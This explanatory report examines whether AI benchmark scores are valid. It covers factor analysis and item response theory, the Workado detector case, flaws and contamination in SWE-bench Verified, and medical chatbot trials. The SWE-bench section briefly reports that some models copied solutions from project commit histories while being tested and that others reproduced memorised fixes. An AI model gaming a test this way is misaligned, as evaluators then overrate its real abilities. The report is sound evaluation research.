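Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. For two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, it was 0.79, and for benchmarks in different categories it was 0.68. (Epoch AI's methods notes give the last two figures the other way round, probably by mistake.)

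This is good evidence of convergent validity but poor evidence of discriminant validity, because a mathematics benchmark predicts the ranking of models on a coding benchmark nearly as well as on another mathematics benchmark. A defender of benchmarks can reply that we should expect this if they all measure a single general capability. In that case, a narrow test could support a broad claim, much as a thermometer in one room can indicate the temperature of a whole house.

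Factor analysis is the usual method for checking whether a few hidden variables, called factors, could have produced the correlations among many tests. In the simplest version, with all scores rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, there is one factor:

score on a test = loading × factor + remainder

The loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the remainder is everything specific to that test, including noise. Suppose that across many models, reading and coding scores correlate at 0.72, reading and mathematics at 0.63, and coding and mathematics at 0.56. A single factor can explain all three correlations if its loadings are 0.9 for reading, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for mathematics, because the correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and so on). The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the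 factor explains:

| Test | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.9 | 81% |
| Coding | 0.8 | 64% |
| Mathematics | 0.7 | 49% |
| Average | | 65% |

Three loadings can nearly always reproduce three correlations, so a serious check needs more tests than this.

Item response theory (IRT) does something similar with individual questions. Test designers developed it for human exams. It assigns each model an ability θ, and each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

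P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

With a discrimination of 1, a model of ability 0 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an easy item of difficulty −1 and a 27% chance on a hard item of difficulty 1. A model of ability 2 has a 95% chance on the easy item and 73% on the hard one. For multiple-choice questions, analysts usually add a minimum for guessing. With four options, the weaker model's chance on the hard item becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or about 45%. Because IRT estimates difficulty separately from ability, evaluators can compare models that answered different questions. Multidimensional versions give each model several abilities instead of one.

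The method can also help find wrong answer keys. On a sound item, stronger models succeed more often than weaker ones, so if they succeed less often, the key is probably wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for this pattern in the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items that showed it most strongly, 95% had wrong keys, according to labels they produced with GPT-5.4.

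IRT estimates are less trustworthy for AI models than for people. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the human testing conditions that the standard methods were designed for. A school exam may have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, whereas a benchmark study may have tens of thousands of questions and a hundred models, many of them closely related.

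### How much a common factor explains

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, analyses one large set of results and also gives figures from three earlier studies, by Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Ruan and colleagues. The table also includes Epoch AI's analysis of its own collection of scores, from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

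| Analysis | Data | Explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 models, 34 tasks | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 models | 65.6% of variance |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 models, 7 benchmarks | about 80% of total variance |
| Epoch AI | up to 39 benchmarks | about half of total variance |
| Kearns, standard method | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | 72% of shared variance |
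| Kearns, revised method | the same | 41% of shared variance |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Shared variance leaves out whatever is specific to a single test, so a factor accounts for a larger share of it than of the total variance. In the three-test example, the factor explains 65% of the total variance but 100% of the shared variance. Ruan's team and Epoch AI used principal component analysis, a related method that summarises all the variance, including noise.

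Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI says it estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that took more than one of them, and that models get a higher index for doing better on harder benchmarks. The index usually tracks models' scores on the individual benchmarks closely. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90, though for one benchmark it was only 0.46. Some of that agreement is automatic, because each benchmark contributes to the index.

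After removing the main component, Epoch AI found a second, much smaller one of borderline statistical significance. Models with high values on it did relatively well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively badly on visual tasks and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were from OpenAI. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled those gaps with estimates from similar data. This may have made the scores look more regular than they are, which would exaggerate the main component.

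Kearns used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 multiple-choice tasks, ranging from counting objects to recognising sarcasm. The standard method produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. But models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it is mostly a stand-in for size. The revised method includes size as a variable and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, as in IRT, instead of a straight line. The dominant factor then splits into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

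The thesis's results suggest that size isn't the main reason for the split. The S-shaped curve gives almost the same three factors without size (41%, 37% and 14%). When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. So the number of factors seems to depend mainly on how the analyst assumes scores rise with ability. Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general ability, since all three increase with model size and therefore tend to rise together.

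Kearns also tested prediction, which matters more for the defence of benchmarks than the number of factors. For each task in turn, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task to learn how those abilities relate to it, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the revised factors, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between the first two could be chance, but size alone did worse than both on every task. A model's performance on some tasks therefore provides information about its performance on others that its size does not. But all 19 tasks come from one collection and have the same multiple-choice format, so this is a fairly easy test of generality.

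### Reasoning and safety come apart

Most of these analyses cover tests of knowledge and skill. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), adds safety tests. Ai2 applied multidimensional IRT to the answers of 100 openly available models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without labelling the benchmarks by purpose. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The table gives the correlations for six of the benchmarks. Ai2's safety scale gives safer models lower values, so the signs in the last column are reversed here to make higher values mean safer.

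| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| GPQA | science reasoning | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| HarmBench | refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | refusing harmful but not harmless requests | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

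The result for BBQ fits the Stanford researchers' suggestion. Squaring the correlations shows that the reasoning dimension accounts for about 72% of the differences between models' BBQ scores, and the safety dimension for less than 1%. The low correlation with safety is weaker evidence, because most of the safety benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and a model could refuse them all and still be biased. The high correlation with reasoning is harder to explain if BBQ mainly measures bias, though it could arise if developers of more capable models had worked harder to reduce bias.

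The common factor doesn't extend to safety. MMLU-Pro scores share only about 4% of their variance with the safety dimension, so a developer can't use a high score on a reasoning test as evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests. Safety scores can also mislead. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, and Ai2 counts a wrong answer as safe, so less capable models look safer.

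Ai2's method, BenchMIRT, was right 79% of the time when predicting whether a model would answer a withheld question correctly, compared with 70% for a simpler rule based on the model's average for the whole benchmark. However, the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on withheld questions. Ai2 notes that BenchMIRT's dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

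Safety may also consist of several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench with a different set of models, found that a single factor doesn't fit the answers well, but couldn't determine what the other dimensions represent. One could be copyright, since Ai2 found that HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less related to the safety dimension than the rest. Other safety tests add little new information. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied IRT to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, and describe such benchmarks as heavily correlated and duplicating one another.

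### From many models to one model

A correlation across a group of models is limited evidence for a release announcement's claims about one model. In the example with three tests, take a model that is one standard deviation above average on the common factor. Its expected mathematics score is 0.7 standard deviations above average, but the part specific to mathematics has a standard deviation of √0.51, or about 0.71. If scores are normally distributed, about one in six such models will be below average at mathematics. So even when one factor explains 65% of the variance, a model can be strong overall and weak at a specific skill.

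Claude models have performed unevenly across subjects. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) calculated separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Relative to their general index, Claude models did better at software engineering across most generations, and worse at mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index. A model can also be uneven within one subject. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes AI that can solve a complex differential equation but may rank 2.11 above 2.9.

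Correlations also look stronger when the models differ widely in age, as Epoch AI warns. One of the benchmarks it compared includes models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank the newest above the oldest. Suppose that a benchmark score is the sum of general ability and a skill specific to that benchmark, and that specific skills vary between models with a standard deviation of 6 points. In a sample covering many years, general ability might have a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between two benchmarks would then be:

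10² / (10² + 6²) = 100 / 136 ≈ 0.74

Among this year's leading models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 4 points. If specific skills vary as much as before, the correlation falls to 16 / 52, or about 0.31. Developers mostly compare their models with current rivals, so the lower correlation is closer to their situation. A benchmark that easily separates this year's models from those of 2022 may be a poor guide to which of two new models is better at something else.

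### When developers train towards the tests

Correlations between benchmark scores can't show why the scores rise together. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a theory in which a general ability affects every test can fit exactly the same data as one in which several distinct abilities happen to be correlated. Epoch AI similarly distinguishes a "deep" world, in which improving one underlying ability makes a model better at everything, from a "contingent" world, in which developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

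The difference matters for tasks that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a model with high scores should also do well on an unfamiliar task, whereas in the contingent world it should do so only if the developer also worked on something similar. The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on coding and agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though such training might generalise well. The truth is probably somewhere between the two worlds.

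Training a model for the tests can also raise its estimated general ability without changing its actual general ability. In the example with three tests, suppose a developer trains on questions very similar to those in the mathematics test and raises that score by one standard deviation, but nothing else improves. The usual regression method for estimating the factor gives mathematics a weight of about 0.17, so the model's estimated general ability rises by about 0.17 standard deviations. If the developer does the same for all three tests, the estimate rises by about 1.04 standard deviations. Combining many benchmarks therefore protects against narrow training only when the developer trains on a few of them rather than all.

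It is difficult to tell from scores alone whether a model was trained on benchmark data or tuned to the benchmark. Land and Bikel found one suspicious case by looking at items with wrong answer keys, which a model should have no legitimate way to match unusually often. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model used to grade other models' answers during training, matched the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on the benchmark data by accident, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark, and its answers aren't enough to tell which.

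A cleaner test of generality would use a new, unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If scores on it still followed the common factor, that would support the deep view. Epoch AI suggests this test but points out that outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. New benchmarks also tend to attract attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias any collection of such tests.

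The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and he has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. ImageNet, a benchmark that Raji and colleagues criticised, is an example. In 2012, a neural network classified its images far more accurately than other programs did, which set off the boom in deep learning. Researchers needed ImageNet only to show which method worked better on the same images, not to measure visual understanding in general, and the winning approach then proved useful for many other problems. Benchmarks can still support comparisons of that kind if the models take the same test under the same conditions and no developer has trained specifically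 for it.

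## Do narrow scores predict performance outside the test?

The most direct way to check whether a score predicts performance outside the test is to measure that performance and compare it with the score. Researchers have done this for a detector of AI-written text, coding agents and medical chatbots. For the detector, only the kind of text changed between test and use. The coding agents' work had to meet a stricter standard than the benchmark's tests, and ordinary people used the chatbots.

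### A detector tested on the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, alleges in its *Complaint* that Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submit. Students in Norway had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, for an undergraduate thesis.

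The advertised figure was close to the 98.2% accuracy on academic text listed on the students' model page, Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (2023). On non-academic text, according to the complaint, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC was also careless with these numbers. Its press release gave 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general text, and an official said the product did no better than a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, and a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human-written ones. If the 53.2% and 74.5% figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human-written texts, since the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. An accuracy of 74.5% is much better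 than a coin toss, though far below 98.3%.

More suitable training data would probably have helped. Sivesind and Winje also list a version for mixed text, built on the same base model. It scored 0.997 out of 1 on Wikipedia text but only 0.829 on research abstracts, using a measure that combines how many AI texts a detector catches with how often its warnings are right.

In August 2025 the FTC voted 3-0 to approve a final order barring Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence. According to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), the company neither admits nor denies the allegations. Because the case was settled, the order doesn't show how a court would have ruled.

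The case was also unusually clear because Workado gave a precise number for a use it hadn't tested, and the FTC alleges that it falsely said the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia. A developer that lists a coding score under "reasoning" makes a much vaguer claim, which would probably be harder to challenge.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Developers long used the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified as their standard measure of coding ability. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests check that the patch fixes the problem and doesn't break anything that worked before.

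OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified to correct faults in an older benchmark, SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original problems, with three people checking each. OpenAI discarded a problem if even one of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3%, and chose the 500 problems in the new benchmark from the rest. It presented the result as a more reliable measure of models' "ability to solve real-world software issues", but warned that models had probably seen the problems in training and that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of what OpenAI wanted to measure. The screeners estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced developer more than an hour.

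Many people then drew much broader conclusions from the score. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) says that it appeared regularly in launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings, and that the trade press treated such scores as proof that a model was ready for business use.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026. Its explanation is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best published result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. It picked out 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found material flaws in 59.4%:

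- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that the task never mentioned. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working patch that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

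The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, though the 362 unaudited problems may also have faults. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The leading score of 80.9% was already close to that limit, so it was plausible that faulty problems were the main reason scores weren't higher.

### How did models score 97%?

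Models soon scored above the supposed limit. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard that ran nearly all models with the same simple harness, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed problems even if all its failures were among them.

OpenAI's evidence points to contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model trained on the real fix can pass a test even when the task leaves out something the test requires.

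OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every problem in the benchmark, varying the approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of at least some original fixes. Gemini reproduced the task and the solution when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so OpenAI used a second model to check whether its prompts had revealed them, and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

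This is convincing evidence that models had seen some of the problems. It doesn't show how many passes came from memory, because OpenAI published examples rather than rates. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI also didn't publish its verdicts on individual problems, so outsiders can't check which flawed problems the newer models pass. OpenAI wasn't neutral, since Anthropic's models had led this benchmark for most of its history, but it did include its own model among the contaminated ones.

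Models may also have been able to pass some of the flawed problems without memorisation. OpenAI called these problems "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. A strong model might guess a function's name from the project's naming conventions, or notice two related bugs while fixing the first and fix those too.

Models may also have looked up the answers while they worked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found some models doing this on a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. They copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every change to the code. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the Vals AI runs.

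The results by difficulty don't settle the question either. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the problems that a developer could fix within 15 minutes, but 50% of the 42 that would take one to four hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 97% and 98%. Memorisation could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on the harder problems, because a model that remembers a fix doesn't have to work it out, but so could an improvement in skill large enough to make even the four-hour problems easy.

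The same puzzle arose with SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement before withdrawing that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken, yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers who reviewed the benchmark judged 34.1% of the problems broken, including 9.4% that were too easy, mainly because their tests check too little. If the other 24.7% were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 75%, so here too the best model must have passed some problems that the engineers considered unfair.

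Contamination and better models probably each explain some of the rise from 81% to 97%, but the published evidence isn't enough to say how much each contributed.

### Would a project accept the patches?

The tests can also be too lenient, passing code that a project's maintainers would reject because it is hard to read, breaks house style or has unwanted side effects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with maintainers' judgments in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It hired four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written patches from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

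The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

Adjusted approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some rejected patches had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

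The maintainers also looked at some patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected one in only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit found that the tests were unfair on more than half of the difficult problems. These findings seem to conflict, but the two teams used different standards. A patch can do what the task asks, as OpenAI's engineers required, and still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept. The maintainers' sample was also small, so the true share of such problems could be as high as 19%.

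METR found that maintainers approved more patches from newer models, so the rising benchmark scores did reflect real improvement. Approval may have risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than the scores, but this difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

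The conditions of the study also affected the gap. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the style problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for, and this favoured the models. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

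Developers may not save time with AI tools even when the tools produce patches that a maintainer would accept. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. At the time, the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

Tests built from professional work could better predict how useful models are in practice. OpenAI recommends GDPval's approach, in which experts in each field write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the whole result. Models are less likely to have memorised private tasks, and grading the whole result means the score doesn't depend on one function name. But METR suspects that GDPval-AA, a version of the test, also overstates how useful models are in people's normal work. Neither organisation reports how large the difference is.

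### Medical knowledge and the people who need it

Medical benchmarks usually give a model a complete description of a case, whereas a patient has to decide what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) tested how much this matters in a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks. The researchers registered the design and analysis of the human experiment in advance but added the tests of models alone later. A *Publisher Correction* (2026) changed only the labels on a chart axis.

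Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose an action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each had help from a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group, the control, could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses.

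The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Right action, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In each group that used a model, people named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

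The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which about a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

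The way the researchers scored conditions may exaggerate the gap between models alone and people using them. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Participants named only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list would have had more chances to be right. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because only one of the five options was correct. On that choice, the models alone averaged 56.3%, at least 12 points more than people who used them.

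Bean and colleagues checked whether simpler tests could have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, and compared the scores with how well people did using each model in each scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while the people using it scored below 20%. This is good evidence that a high MedQA score doesn't guarantee good results with users, but weaker evidence that MedQA has no predictive value, because there were only three models and some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus, for example). Noise in such small samples would hide a moderate correlation.

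Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient didn't predict human results well either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results for each scenario didn't correlate with the human results. They were slightly better at predicting which scenarios people would find hard when choosing an action.

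### When did medical ability carry over better?

Participants in Bean's experiment used the models between August and October 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. The closest large study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tests one possible remedy, letting the model lead the conversation. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot. One version let users lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

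The versions that interviewed users were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that users steered. The researchers counted a list of diagnoses as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. Versions that asked standard medical questions reached 77.5% accuracy, and versions that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

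This suggests that better interviewing can recover some of the information patients leave out. But Breda and colleagues graded the chatbot's list, not what users understood or did next, so their result addresses only the first of the two losses in Bean's study. The standard chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. Google researchers ran Breda's study, and participants reported their own diagnoses.

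Users with medical training can get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. The difficulty of the cases may also have contributed, because a model has more room to help when people would otherwise fail. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model identified granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, and none of the others did. Bean and colleagues used common conditions that many people could recognise or look up, and they say that results might differ for rare ones.

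A better diagnosis also has to lead to better treatment before a patient benefits. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities, where 103 clinical officers worked with or without a language model built into their medical records system. They treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but this wasn't statistically significant. Failures were so rare that, even with this many patients, the possible effects ranged from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The trial found no sign that the model harmed patients.

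## How much do a model's answers change between runs and wordings?

A model can get almost the same score twice while answering many of the questions differently. Suppose it always solves 300 of a benchmark's 500 items and has a 50% chance on each of the other 200. Its expected score is 80%, and two runs will typically differ by about 2 points. But on average 100 of the 500 items will flip, meaning that they get a different verdict in the second run. Flips from wrong to right largely cancel out flips from right to wrong, so the headline score is a poor guide to how many there are. A prompt is unstable if the same model gets different verdicts on it across repeated runs or equivalent wordings.

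*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise that comes from re-running a model from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. If *p* is the model's chance of solving an item, then for a single run:

total variance per item = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* between items

In the example, this is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. Averaging many runs reduces the 0.10, which comes from the model's inconsistency, but not the 0.06, which comes from the choice of questions.

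### Where the variation comes from

Random sampling is the most familiar cause of flips. Temperature zero removes it, but answers can still vary because of the hardware. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the order of addition depends on the batch. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, this changes only the last digits of the model's probabilities, which matters when the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where a rounding difference turns "eggs" into "butter" and the model continues its answer from that word.

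*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy at temperature zero varied across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 nearly eliminated the variation. Providers can also run software that always adds numbers in the same order, but it is slower. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output slowed a batch of 11 from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

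The input can vary too. Evaluators may word the same instruction differently, label the options with letters or numbers, or leave a stray space at the end. They may also include irrelevant text, as users often do when they paste in a long document.

The last source of variation is the grader. A grading program may not recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format, and a language model used as a judge also varies between runs and wordings. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges with differently worded instructions that had the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both wordings on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven.

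Users face most of this variation too, because their requests go through the same sampling and shared hardware, and they phrase things in many ways. Sensitivity to these conditions is therefore a property of the model, or of the model and the system that runs it, although the evaluator decides which temperature and wording the score reflects. Users don't have a grader, so any flip the grader causes is a property of the test.

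### Meaningless text in front of the question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put meaningless text in front of benchmark questions and measured how much each model's accuracy changed on each question. The text was about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, each three to eight random letters long. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Each model answered every question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it (twice for each of ten texts), at temperature 1. The models used no reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed.

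The change on a question is the model's accuracy with the text minus its accuracy without it. Zhang and colleagues summarise these changes with two measures:

- **Instability** is the mean absolute change per question, so a gain of 30 points and a loss of 30 points both count as 30.
- **Worst-tail degradation** is the mean loss on the 10% of questions where the model lost the most.

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 100% to 40% on one question out of ten, rises from 40% to 100% on another, and stays the same on the rest. Its average doesn't change, but its instability is 12 points and its worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

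The results for MMLU-Pro show the same kind of cancellation:

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
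| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points on average but 26.2 points on the worst tenth of the questions. GPT-4.1's average didn't change, so a developer could accurately report that irrelevant text had no effect on its score, even though the model lost almost 20 points on a tenth of the questions. Across all four benchmarks, the highest instability was 13.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the highest worst-tail degradation was 53.2 points for Mistral Large 3, both on GPQA.

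Instability and worst-tail degradation would both be above zero even if the text had no effect. If a model's true accuracy on a question is 50%, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 16 points by chance alone. Instability uses absolute values, so chance gains and losses don't cancel out. Worst-tail degradation uses the worst 10% of questions, which partly selects questions where accuracy fell by chance. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of simulated results from the answers given without the text, treating some of those answers as if the text had been there. They then subtracted the average instability and worst-tail degradation in these simulations from the observed values. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced instability from 6.7 to 4.6 points and worst-tail degradation from 36.8 to 26.2 points.

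Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the average noise is only an approximate correction. They also used half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, so that bad luck in the first half couldn't inflate the result. This gave a loss of 29.0 points for GPT-5.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.9 to 38.1, so the large losses are not just noise.

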